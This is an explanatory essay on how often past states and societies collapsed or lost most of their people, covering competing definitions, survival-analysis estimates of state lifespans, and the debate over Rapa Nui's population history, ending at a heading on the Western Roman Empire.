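# How often past societies collapsed, and what that implies for the risk of mass depopulation

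## What collapse, depopulation and base rate mean

Societal collapse is a fairly fast and lasting loss of government, economy and dense settlement together. Archaeologists and historians use the word for cases as different as the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, and Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi that its people had left by around 1300. Some of these episodes killed or scattered most of the people in a region, while others ended a dynasty but left the farmers mostly in place. Plagues, famines and wars have also killed a noticeable share of the world's population, sometimes without bringing down any government.

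People who forecast catastrophes have tried to use this record to calculate how often disasters happened and, from that, the chance of one in the next hundred years. The result depends heavily on which events they count. Counting fallen dynasties gives a high rate, while counting only events that killed a tenth of humanity gives a very low one, and both kinds of event may be called collapses.

### What it is that collapses

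In *Goliath's Curse*, a history that runs from the first cities to modern state failure, Kemp (2025) distinguishes several events that people tend to call collapse. State collapse is when a government falls apart, economic collapse is when an economy breaks down, as in the Great Depression, and population collapse is when a large number of people die. Kemp uses societal collapse only for cases in which all of these structures break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time, and adds that most states did not end that way.

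Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that imposes rules on the people of a territory and extracts resources from them. A state termination is the end of such a government's independent rule over its territory, whether or not anyone dies. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, during a civil war. Kemp reports that a decade later deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, though school enrolment and adult literacy had got worse. One modern country proves little about ancient empires, but Somalia shows that some death rates can fall after a government disappears.

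The best-known definition of collapse does not mention deaths. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Tainter (1988) defines it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". That level of complexity must have lasted, or been developing, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter treats the break-up of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire building, not a collapse. The loss must take no more than a few decades; anything slower is a decline. Tainter's signs of collapse include weaker central control, less specialised work, less trade, fewer monuments and a smaller territory under one ruler, but not a fall in population. One can accept this definition without accepting Tainter's explanation for collapse, diminishing returns on complexity, which Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) later built into a simulation in *Toward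 a General Theory of Societal Collapse*.

Tainter's definition of collapse covers events with very different consequences. Northern invaders sacked the capital of the Western Chou, a Chinese dynasty, in 771 BC. The five centuries of division that followed produced Confucius, the rival schools of classical Chinese philosophy and many technical advances. In Mycenaean Greece, by contrast, the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh, and Tainter cites estimates that the population fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Tainter counts both as collapses because both were political simplifications, so nobody can infer a death rate from the number of collapses in his sense.

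In *Collapse*, the geographer Diamond (2011) defines collapse as a severe fall in "human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" that affects a large area and lasts a long time. He admits that the line between collapse and milder decline is arbitrary. He counts two common events as milder: conquest by a close neighbour that leaves the region's population and complexity unchanged, and the replacement of one governing elite by another. In a later essay on the book, available on the website RealKM, he also excludes the fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846–1851 because he considers it temporary. Because of the "and/or", a collapse rate based on this definition would count regions that lost only complexity together with regions that lost their people.

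Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) start from the question of why collapse is bad. In *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, they argue that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people and cannot easily regain it. They object to Tainter that simplification sometimes saves a society. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire drastically cut back its government, moved to an economy of self-sufficient manors, and survived, which Tainter himself describes as a rejuvenation. They also imagine an island state that the rising sea makes uninhabitable, so that its government dissolves and its people leave. On their definition, only the government has collapsed if neighbouring countries take the people in and provide for them, but the society has collapsed too if no one will take them.

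The same test applies to an old debate about the Maya. Scholars agree that the class of divine kings largely disappeared at the end of the classic period, between about 900 and 1000. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo write in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that it remains unclear whether the missing people died of hunger, war and disease or moved away in search of something better. By their definition, it was a societal collapse only if the people died.

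This definition is probably the closest to what people fear, and the hardest to apply to the distant past. Excavators can show that a town emptied, but seldom whether most of its inhabitants had enough to eat in the years before. Diamond concedes in the RealKM essay that even for the best-studied collapses, nobody knows whether people starved, resettled, or dwindled because deaths slightly outnumbered births.

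Regional depopulation is a cruder measure that avoids some of this difficulty. It means that a region loses at least half its people within about a century, through death or departure. Cahokia seems to meet this definition. The city lost half its population within fifty years, and according to Kemp, a little over a century later the city and an area stretching hundreds of kilometres to its south-east were empty. The measure's drawback is that it counts people who moved away the same as people who died.

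### One valley, three misfortunes

State termination, societal collapse and regional depopulation often happen together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a valley kingdom of 100,000 people has a king, a tax office, a mint and a market town. A neighbouring empire defeats the king's army and sends a governor. About 500 soldiers die. The governor keeps the clerks, and the mint puts a different ruler's head on the coins. This is only a state termination. Tainter would find no loss of complexity, and Diamond would class it with the milder declines.

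Two generations later a plague kills 55,000 people in eight years. The governor dies, and the emperor sends another. Half the market stalls stand empty, but the courts still sit and coins still circulate. This is a regional depopulation. No state has ended and the society has not collapsed, though under Diamond's "and/or" definition it might count as collapsed if the population stayed low for long enough.

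After two more centuries the valley has filled up again. The empire runs short of money and recalls its garrison and officials but keeps ruling its other provinces. Within thirty years the mint has closed, nobody collects taxes or keeps records, and the townspeople have scattered to farms in the hills. About 90,000 people still live in the valley. This is a societal collapse without depopulation. It is not a state termination, because the valley lost its own state long ago and the empire still exists. Before calling it a collapse, Steel and colleagues would want to know whether the farmers could feed and defend themselves.

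Kemp's sketch of Roman Britain offers a rough parallel to the last episode. A woman born there in 360 could have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins and soldiers. At sixty, she would have been living in a country with no large towns, currency or Roman administrators, though the empire continued elsewhere.

### How large an event has to be

A region can empty without the world's population changing much. If all 100,000 people in the valley died, that would be about one person in 80,000 in a world of 8 billion. Forecasters who study risks to humanity as a whole therefore define thresholds as shares of the world's population. A 1% event kills at least 1% of the world's people within about ten years, and a 10% event kills at least 10%. Today those thresholds are about 80 million and 800 million deaths. Around 1500, when the world had roughly half a billion people, 5 million deaths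 would have been a 1% event.

These thresholds follow *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2022), a machine-learning researcher's attempt to count such events. Other forecasters use slightly different definitions. A series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Tamay (2021) wrote and summarised in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. This definition uses a shorter window and counts the net change in population, so births offset deaths. A war that killed 1% of humanity every year for a decade, while births outnumbered all other deaths by nearly as much, would be a 10% event by Steinhardt's measure but would barely register as a fall under the Metaculus definition.

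A depopulation disaster is either a regional depopulation or a 10% event, and the two need separate counts. For example, a pandemic that killed one person in ten everywhere would be a 10% event but not a regional depopulation, because no region would lose half its people.

A population can also shrink over generations because people have too few children to replace themselves. This slow decline is a different process, and the historical cases of plague, famine, war and abandonment do not measure it.

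### From a count to a rate

A base rate is the number of past events of a kind divided by the time, or the number of societies, in which they could have happened. The result depends heavily on which divisor is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that historians know of 100 states spread over 5,000 years, that each lasted 300 years on average, and that ten ended in societal collapse. Then 10 per cent of states ended that way. The states existed for a combined 30,000 years, so a given state had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of collapse in any one year. Somewhere in the world, a collapse happened about once every 500 years. All three rates are correct, but they measure different things, and an argument that switches between them can change the apparent danger several-fold.

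The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable to the case at hand. Steinhardt begins with it because stories about the future tend to be too specific to be probable, whereas past cases actually happened. He uses two classes, events that killed a large share of humanity and extinctions of other species, though neither is obviously the right one. Kemp makes a similar complaint about Diamond's book, in which four of the five historical cases are small, isolated communities, and prefers a set of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. Diamond's defence in the RealKM essay is that isolation makes it easier to see what caused a decline, without interference from neighbours. That is a fair reason to use these cases to study causes, but it doesn't justify using them to estimate how often societies collapse, because Diamond picked both the failures and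 the survivors, such as the Pacific island of Tikopia, for what they could teach.

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If that chance is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is 1 − λ multiplied by itself T times. Divide each year into shorter and shorter slices, each with its small share of the risk, and the product settles on a simple formula:

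Chance of no event in T years = exp(−λT)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For an event that happens on average once in a thousand years, λ is 0.001. Over a century λT is 0.1, and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that the event does not happen and a nearly 10 per cent chance that it happens at least once. Over a thousand years, the chance that it does not happen is still about 37 per cent.

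Many forecasters multiply the yearly rate by the number of years instead of using the exponential formula. Steinhardt does this for 10% events, multiplying 0.002 a year by 25 years to get 5 per cent. The formula gives almost the same result, 4.9 per cent. Over 500 years, however, the shortcut gives 100 per cent, compared with 63 per cent from the formula.

The formula assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard changes, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λT. For example, fifty years at 0.001 followed by fifty at 0.003 add up to 0.2, which gives an 82 per cent chance of a century without the event. Only evidence about the world can show whether the hazard has changed.

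When λ is uncertain, putting a single best guess into the formula makes long periods without an event look less likely than they are. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. The average is 0.001, as before, and the chance of no event over one century hardly changes, from 90.5 to 90.9 per cent. Over a thousand years it rises from 37 to 53 per cent, because a millennium without an event is very likely if the lower rate is the true one.

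### Four readings of the record

Scholars and forecasters interpret the record in four main ways. Tainter and Kemp, for different reasons, see the end of states as normal and as something large power structures tend to bring on themselves. Many archaeologists and historians prefer to speak of transformation, and hold that most people survive the fall of their rulers, keep much of their language and customs, and sometimes live better afterwards. Steinhardt and others who count deaths hold that disasters become rarer in a regular pattern as they grow larger, so common disasters provide some evidence about rare ones. Others hold that nuclear weapons and a worldwide economy have changed the danger so much that old rates are a poor guide. Kemp agrees that future collapses look far grimmer than past ones, but still thinks history is the best guide available.

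## The view that states normally fall

Every state in history has ended, except those that exist today. Kemp puts the average life of a state at 326 years, but empires that covered more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average. Individual states lasted from four years, for China's Later Han dynasty, to more than a thousand, for the Byzantine Empire. Taagepera, a political scientist whose tables of empire sizes underlie much of the later work, found that few states reached a thousand years and that empires seldom stayed near their greatest extent for more than a few centuries.

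On this view, long survival needs a special explanation. Invaders, droughts and coups bring states down, but most states survive several such shocks before one destroys them, so something must weaken them in the meantime. Tainter and Kemp explain this weakening differently.

### Why running a state gets more expensive

*Social complexity and sustainability* (2006) gives the easiest account of Tainter's mechanism to follow. A society meets a problem, such as raiders or a run of bad harvests, and responds by adding soldiers, another layer of officials or an irrigation system. This usually works, so people keep doing it. But each addition has to be staffed and maintained permanently, and before fossil fuels that meant farmers worked harder. People also try the least expensive remedies first, so later ones cost more for the same benefit. Economists call this a declining marginal return, meaning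 that each extra unit of spending brings a smaller gain. Eventually the state spends its reserves just to maintain itself, and its taxpayers get little back. It then falls to an invasion it could once have repelled.

Diminishing returns are easy to find in particular activities. In northern Greece, farmers who worked 200 hours a year on a hectare got about fifteen times as much per hour as farmers who worked 2,000. Tainter also divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because life expectancy cannot rise tenfold, so almost any growth in that share will push the ratio down.

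Rome is the main historical case. Conquest was profitable at first, because the victors seized wealth that other peoples had stored up. Afterwards Rome had to pay for each province's garrison and government out of the yearly harvest. In AD 64 Nero cut the silver in the denarius, the main coin, from 98 to 93 per cent, and two centuries of further cuts made it worthless. Between 235 and 284 the empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine then doubled the army and enlarged the government, but this only preserved existing territory. Peasants fled the taxes, fields went out of cultivation, and in 476 Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

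Tainter does not think every state must fall. Byzantium cut its costs by giving soldiers land in place of most of their pay. Early modern Europe, where the interest on war loans rose from 18 per cent in the 1520s to 49 per cent in the 1550s, kept going on resources from overseas and later on fossil fuels, which Tainter attributes partly to luck. These exceptions make the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because any fall can be attributed to diminishing returns and any survival to simplification or new resources. A real test would need a separate measure of complexity, but evidence on how complexity changed over time is scarce, according to *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which simulates Tainter's theory.

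Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to put the theory into a formula and fit it to the territory of fourteen empires:

Yearly growth rate of territory = r × (1 − exp(αt))

Here t is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), r sets the pace of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. The empire expands before the peak, while the bracket is positive, and then shrinks faster and faster once the bracket turns negative. In the best fit for Britain, the burden grows by about 7 per cent a year. The Colonial Service, which staffed the empire overseas, grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

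The match is suggestive, but more than half of those posts date from after 1938, when the empire was already past its fitted peak of 1923. The extra officials may have been a response to the strain and not its cause. The burden in the formula also depends only on time, so anything that steadily got worse would fit equally well. Roman and colleagues smooth away some abrupt losses as quirks of record-keeping, including the 90 per cent of its area that the Portuguese Empire lost between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real, because Brazil became independent in 1822. They also leave out Rome, Tainter's central example, because its history does not meet their premises.

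### How rulers weaken their own states

Kemp calls the large power structures of history Goliaths, which he defines as collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In his account, rulers take grain and labour by force or the threat of it, then use the proceeds to pay for more soldiers and take still more. Wealth collects among rich families, who fight over a few positions of power. Everyone else grows poorer and has less reason to defend the government, while the demand for more wears out the fields. The state may look as strong as ever from outside until a drought, epidemic or invasion breaks it. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp and his co-authors cite a calculation that the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible,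 in which one person would hold all the surplus.

In Tainter's account, officials solve real problems but need more and more resources to do so, whereas in Kemp's, the rulers are a large part of the problem. So a fairly equal society with a growing bureaucracy should be at risk of collapse if Tainter is right and reasonably safe if Kemp is. *The People's History of Collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Kemp's book, highlights the hopeful side of his argument, that democratic participation makes societies more resilient.

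The simulation in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* shows that the mechanism can work in theory. Factions produce more inside a state than outside it, so they have a reason to stay while inequality builds up. The correction usually comes in one large event, sometimes the complete collapse of the state. The mechanism is harder to test against history, because every state in Kemp's account is some kind of Goliath and every one of them ends, so the endings alone cannot show that domination caused them. Comparing inequality with lifespan across many states would help, but in the BBC article Kemp and his co-authors still list the search for causes as their next step.

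Critics also doubt that states are similar enough to average. Kemp cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow among those who object to projecting the modern idea of a state onto ancient societies. He replies that a broad definition can cover both the Egypt of the pharaohs and the modern United States. In 2006 the historian Susan Reynolds raised a similar doubt about the word "empire", which is applied to Rome, Britain and the Mongols although they had few meaningful features in common. Such objections weaken an average more than an account of one state, because a mean lifespan of 326 years describes a typical state only if the states in the sample were roughly alike.

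### What 324 and 440 count

The two figures count different sets of states from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the full collection of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties around 3100 BC to 2021. Kemp merged Taagepera's surveys with an encyclopedia of empires and two databases, one of them the Seshat databank of world history, then added 22 entries, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The 324 are the pre-modern states, from 2000 BC to AD 1800, that Kemp and five co-authors used to study whether states age. A Washington State University press release describes the 324 as spanning five millennia, which fits the full collection better.

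Definitions of a state's end also vary. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes a "maximalist" version that follows the dates historians commonly give and a "minimalist" one in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A separate set covers the 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. The introduction to *Goliath's Curse* mentions over 300 states but does not specify which version yields the mean of 326 years. A stricter definition of an ending would exclude some changes of dynasty and so lengthen the average life.

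Kemp excluded 30 candidates because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. Among them are the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Moche of Peru, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The decision is reasonable for a study of lifespans, but it removes several of the most famous collapses, so MOROS is unsuitable for estimating how common collapse was.

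### Whether old states are more fragile

If Tainter or Kemp is right, a state's risk of ending should rise with age, because costs or inequality take time to build up. If only random shocks end states, and all states are equally sturdy, the risk should be the same at any age. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities using survival analysis, a method also used to study animal deaths and machine failures. For each age, the analyst calculates what share of the states that lasted that long ended soon afterwards. That share, expressed per year, is the hazard rate.

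Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, applied the method to the 324 states and to 291 polities from Seshat in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). In both sets the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The rise remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short because families run out of heirs or quarrel over the succession. They also tried both early and late estimates for disputed dates. But Seshat was one of Kemp's sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two sets is weaker support than it seems.

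A person's risk of death, by contrast, keeps doubling every few years. According to the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states*, the levelling-off is why some states persisted for millennia. It also makes headlines like Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) misleading, since the data don't show that states expire at 200. Individual states may still keep weakening after the average risk levels off. Fragile states fall first, so the survivors at any great age are unusually sturdy, and that alone can hold the average risk down.

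An earlier study found no ageing at all. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman examined the empires in Taagepera's tables from 3000 BC to AD 600 (42 by Kemp's count, 41 by others') and found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Their mean life was about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reached the same conclusion with 168 empires, whose mean life was 298 years, so Arbesman's small sample may not explain why his result differs. If the hazard is constant, half of all empires should have ended by 69 per cent of the mean, which is 207 years, and the actual figure was 210. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, should equal the mean, and it was 310. Ciliberti adds that passing such a test does not prove that the hazard is constant.

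Ciliberti does not discuss Scheffer's result, and the choice of cases may explain part of the disagreement. One of Kemp's criteria for a state is that its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That would tend to exclude kingdoms that ended when their founder died, and leaving out such short-lived states makes young states look less likely to end than they were. Ciliberti's list does include several very brief empires, among them Zenobia's Palmyra and the Third Reich. The two lists also differ in what they treat as one state. Ciliberti joins Rome and Byzantium into a single empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

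Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in the Washington State University release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, which suggests ageing. Yet a study that Kemp describes fitted 22 dynasties to a power law, a pattern in which a dynasty's yearly risk of ending falls the longer it has lasted. Twenty-two dynasties are too few to show which pattern is right.

Ciliberti also finds that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and kept it until the end. Only longer-lasting empires shrank noticeably, over the last fifth of their existence. He infers that rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, probably ended the large empires. This fits badly with the smooth decline in Roman and colleagues' formula, and somewhat badly with Tainter, though a state can be close to bankruptcy without having lost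 any land.

The evidence for ageing is decent but unsettled. Scheffer and colleagues have larger samples and two databases, but the empires in Ciliberti's study closely fit a constant hazard, meaning a risk of ending that does not change with age. Some outside support for ageing comes from Kemp and his co-authors, who report that the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts just before their populations crashed. But that evidence concerns populations, which can rise and fall without a state.

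### From a mean life to a yearly risk

If a state's risk of falling is constant over time, its yearly risk is one divided by the mean lifespan. A mean of 326 years gives a risk of 0.31 per cent a year and a chance of lasting a century of exp(−100/326), or about 74 per cent. The same calculation for the other samples gives a fairly wide range of results.

| Sample | Cases | Mean life in years | Risk per year | Chance of lasting a century |
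|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, all states | over 300 | 326 | 0.31% | 74% |
| Kemp, empires over 1 million km² | 59 | 155 | 0.65% | 52% |
| Ciliberti, empires | 168 | 298 | 0.34% | 71% |
| Arbesman, ancient empires | 41 | 220 | 0.45% | 63% |

If the risk depends on age, the 74 per cent chance of surviving a century is wrong for most actual states. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk starts at 0.05 per cent a year, rises in a straight line to 0.4 per cent at age 200 and stays there. The mean life is then about 330 years, almost exactly Kemp's figure. But a new state has an 87 per cent chance of surviving its first century. A state that reaches 100 has a 73 per cent chance of reaching 200, and the chance of surviving each later century is 67 per cent. Using the mean alone would therefore understate young states' chances of survival and overstate those of old ones.

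If new states replace old ones at a steady pace, 0.31 per cent is still the right average for a large group of states of mixed ages, because the errors for young and old states cancel out. It gives a rough estimate of how many states in such a group will end in a century, but not reliable odds for any one of them.

### Why this is not a rate of mass death

Kemp says that most states did not end in societal collapse, and he argues that many people were better off when one did. An ending in MOROS may be the ruin of a whole society, a coup that replaced one dynasty with another, or a change in the form of government, for which Kemp's example is Rome's passage from republic to empire. If the old rate applied to the 205 states that exist today, one would end about every nineteen months, but that ending could be as limited as a change of dynasty or form of government.

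Many states ended because a neighbour conquered them, though historians have not sorted all the cases. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) simulates the large farming states of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. The simulated states expand, conquer one another's territory and occasionally collapse. Neighbours can annex a whole state piece by piece, and a state that can no longer expand splits in civil war once its warriors grow too numerous for the land that feeds them. In the model, constant warfare and frequent annexation can reproduce much of the historical pattern of states, including how long they lasted, without any emptying of the countryside. The model cannot show how many people conquest killed, because Bennett assumes that rulers and warriors live on 5 per cent of what the land can support, and that in a lost battle most of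 the defeated warriors die while the farmers get new rulers.

Converting the termination rate into a rate of depopulation requires multiplying it by the share of endings in which most of the people died or left, but MOROS does not give that share. CSER warns that the dataset does not separate collapses with heavy loss of population from simple losses of sovereignty, and plans to code each case as a collapse, transformation, conquest or dynastic shift. Even that coding would miss disasters that a state survived. Tainter estimates that the plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541 killed between a quarter and a third of the population. The Byzantine Empire lost taxpayers and soldiers on that scale but survived, so those deaths do not appear in a list of when states ended.

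## The view that people usually outlast a collapse

When a state fell, the farmers it had taxed often went on working the same land and speaking the same language. Many archaeologists and historians therefore prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse". If they are right, most state terminations killed few people.

### What remains when a state goes

Kemp shares much of this view. He notes that around 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire. The poem "Curse of Akkad" mourns the destruction of the capital of an empire that ruled the Near East more than 4,000 years ago. But Kemp writes in *The rewards of ruin*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, that people went on living in the city and new kings later ruled it.

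Egypt's Old Kingdom fell around 2181 BC. The tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor, describes people so hungry that they ate their own children. Kemp reports signs of drought and conflict from this time, but none of mass death or cannibalism, and the tombs of commoners became richer and more numerous. He thinks the written accounts exaggerate, because Ankhtifi wanted to appear as a saviour and later scribes worked for a pharaoh who wanted to justify his rule.

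The lack of evidence of mass death in Egypt is only a weak reason to doubt that it happened. Kemp himself stresses that peasants left few traces, and that about 90 per cent of the Roman Empire's people lived in the countryside even at its height. If the remains are too faint to show how most people lived, they can't show how many died either.

Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of a book on ancient collapses, attributes the popular picture of collapse partly to how research reaches the public. High-profile journals favour definitive results, and reporters then turn slow changes into single deadly events. In 2012 *The Times of India* announced that climate had killed the Harappan (Indus Valley) civilisation. The research paper behind the story described a gradual process from about 3,900 years ago, in which settlements shrank, people abandoned many sites and the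 centre of settlement moved east. Even this gradual change may have reduced the population, since a smaller settled area can mean fewer people.

The sharpest exchange followed *Questioning Collapse*, a 2010 book edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, in which specialists on the societies in Diamond's book disputed his account. According to a 2010 review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse*, they objected that there is more to a society's survival than population size and complexity, and that millions of Maya are alive today. They also argued that a society cannot "choose" to fail, because different people in it make different decisions. One contributor noted that the Norse colony in Greenland lasted longer than any of the modern societies that Diamond counts as successes.

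In a review of the book in *Nature*, Diamond replied that it made no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" when most of its people had vanished. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010), in *Requesting Full Disclosure and Correction of Factual Errors*, said his piece "masquerades as an impartial book review". The Savage Minds reviewer considers this a dispute about interpretation, not facts. That is fair as far as the word "collapse" goes, but the number of people left in a region is a factual question. The existence of living descendants doesn't answer it, because a surviving tenth of a population can have millions of descendants a thousand years later.

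### Societies that adapted to a changing climate

Climate historians have made a similar case. In the 2010s several borrowed the idea of resilience, a system's capacity to keep functioning through a disturbance, from the ecologist C. S. Holling. Coen (2024), in *What's Next for Histories of Climate Change*, describes two examples. Georgina Endfield found that society in colonial Mexico did not break down under floods, droughts and frosts, because farming communities worked together across social divides to build dams and irrigation works. Dagomar Degroot showed how the Dutch profited from the unusually cold winters of the seventeenth century. Their whalers, for instance, learned to corner whales between icebergs.

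Coen, a historian of science, objects that such histories tend to treat the survival of the existing order as success. She quotes a study of a drought in the sixteenth-century Ottoman Empire, which concluded that the burden of resilience "fell on those least able to bear it". An empire can get through a famine by letting some of its subjects starve, so its survival doesn't show that its people were never in danger.

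Larger samples support the claim that outcomes vary. *Navigating polycrisis* uses a database of past crises and counts how many of 13 bad outcomes, including civil war, mass mortality and collapse, occurred in each of 169 cases. Some societies suffered many of these outcomes, and a few suffered none that the sources record. Not every climate shock led to a severe crisis. But the researchers set out to collect crises, so their sample can't be used to estimate the share of all shocks that passed harmlessly.

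### Diamond's account of Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui is the best test of the two views because its people could hardly leave once they had no wood for large canoes. The Pacific island covers 164 square kilometres and is more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land. A sharp fall in population after the wood ran out would have meant deaths, whereas an emptied region elsewhere may only mean that people moved away.

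The best-known version of the collapse story is Diamond's *Easter Island's End* (1995). In his account, Polynesian settlers arrived around AD 400 and cleared the forest to plant gardens, gather fuel, build canoes and move their giant statues, while rats ate the palm nuts. The palm died out soon after 1400. Porpoise bones disappear from the rubbish heaps around 1500, because nobody could build boats for hunting at sea. Soil washed away, harvests fell, and warriors replaced the hereditary chiefs. From around 1700 the population crashed to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size.

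Nobody counted the people of Easter Island before the crash. European visitors in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries estimated about 2,000 islanders. Diamond cites estimates of 7,000 to 20,000 for the peak, based on the density of archaeological sites. He finds the higher figures plausible given the island's size and fertility, and he thinks the hundreds of statues also imply a large population. The size of the crash therefore depends on a guess about the peak, and if the peak was about 3,000, there was little or no crash.

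Diamond also relies on oral traditions of cannibalism and on human bones in the later rubbish heaps. Savage Minds' *Easter Island Genocide or Ecocide* (2005) denies that there is any archaeological evidence of cannibalism or starvation. It adds that outsiders collected most of the island's myths after the disasters of the 1860s, when raiders and disease removed the people who traditionally kept them. Both sides agree that the island lost its forest.

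### Gardens, radiocarbon and ancient DNA

One check on the peak population is how many people the island could feed. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept moisture in the soil and added nutrients. An earlier satellite survey put these gardens at 4.9 to 21.1 square kilometres, and other researchers used that estimate to argue for a population of more than 16,000. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) found only 0.76 square kilometres in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*. They trained a program on gardens they had identified on the ground, then applied it to satellite images in short-wave infrared, which separates kinds of rock and soil better than the wavelengths used in the earlier survey. They calculated that the gardens could feed at most about 3,900 people, and that the island as a whole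 probably supported about 3,000.

Those numbers are inconsistent, because 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population calculation uses 760. If the smaller area is right, the same method gives at most about 390 people. Europeans met far more than that, so the islanders must have grown most of their food elsewhere or the survey must have missed most of the gardens. If 760 hectares is right, the gardens covered 7.6 square kilometres, within the range of the earlier survey. Either way, this study is weak evidence for a small peak population.

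Radiocarbon dates offer a check that does not depend on harvests. Archaeologists often assume that more people leave more datable remains, so the number of dates from each period roughly tracks the population. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) used this method on 244 dates from 95 sites in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*. They found population declines before Europeans arrived and linked them to long-term climate changes that reduced the food available per person.

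In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) argue that those declines are an artefact of radiocarbon calibration. Laboratories have to convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years with a calibration curve. Where the curve is steep, as it is between about 1375 and 1500, the usual procedure can create false peaks, which look like a rise followed by a crash.

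To avoid this, DiNapoli and colleagues simulated the radiocarbon dates that different population histories would leave and compared them with 201 real dates. They built four models in which the population grows and then levels off. In three of them, palm cover, climate or both could also affect the population. For each model, they chose values for factors such as the growth rate, calculated the population curve, and simulated dates with realistic measurement errors. They repeated this many times and kept the 1,000 closest matches. All four models gave steady growth until Europeans arrived in 1722, and the dips in the real record fell within the range that chance and calibration produce.

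The result is good evidence against a crash caused by deforestation or drought, but the sample is small. The dates could not show which of the four models was best, and none of the models included a crash from another cause, such as war.

The strongest evidence comes from DNA. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a French museum. These people probably lived after the supposed crash but before the 1860s. When a population shrinks, later generations descend from fewer ancestors, and nearby genetic variants tend to be inherited together. The team used the strength of this pattern at different distances along the chromosomes to estimate how many people were having children in earlier generations. The estimate for Rapa Nui was lowest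 about 28 generations before these islanders were born, close to when the first settlers arrived, and rose steadily afterwards.

Several histories could produce a similar curve, so Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also simulated the island's past. Each simulated population shrank once at settlement and could shrink again later. The simulations that best matched the real genomes had no second fall, and those in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived a second fall did not fit. A separate check, on long stretches where a person's two copies of the DNA are identical, excluded only falls to a fifth or less of the earlier population. So the losses that Diamond describes look very unlikely, but a loss of a quarter or a third remains possible. The method also estimates how many people passed on their genes rather than the total population.

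The genetic study is also a more independent confirmation than the radiocarbon and garden studies. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who had attacked Diamond's account in *Questioning Collapse*, co-authored both of those but not the genetic study.

Easter Island's population did collapse later, in the 1860s. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and only a few returned. Smallpox followed, and the population fell to an estimated 110. If about 3,000 people had lived there before, roughly 96 per cent of them died or disappeared. Hunt and Lipo call the tragedy "not ecocide but genocide". Yet *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* still lists Easter Island beside Rome among past collapses in which the climate or misuse of the environment played a part. The case probably doesn't belong in an estimate of how often societies ruin themselves, but it does belong,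 dated to the 1860s, in an estimate of how often regions lose most of their people.

### The end of the Western Roman Empire

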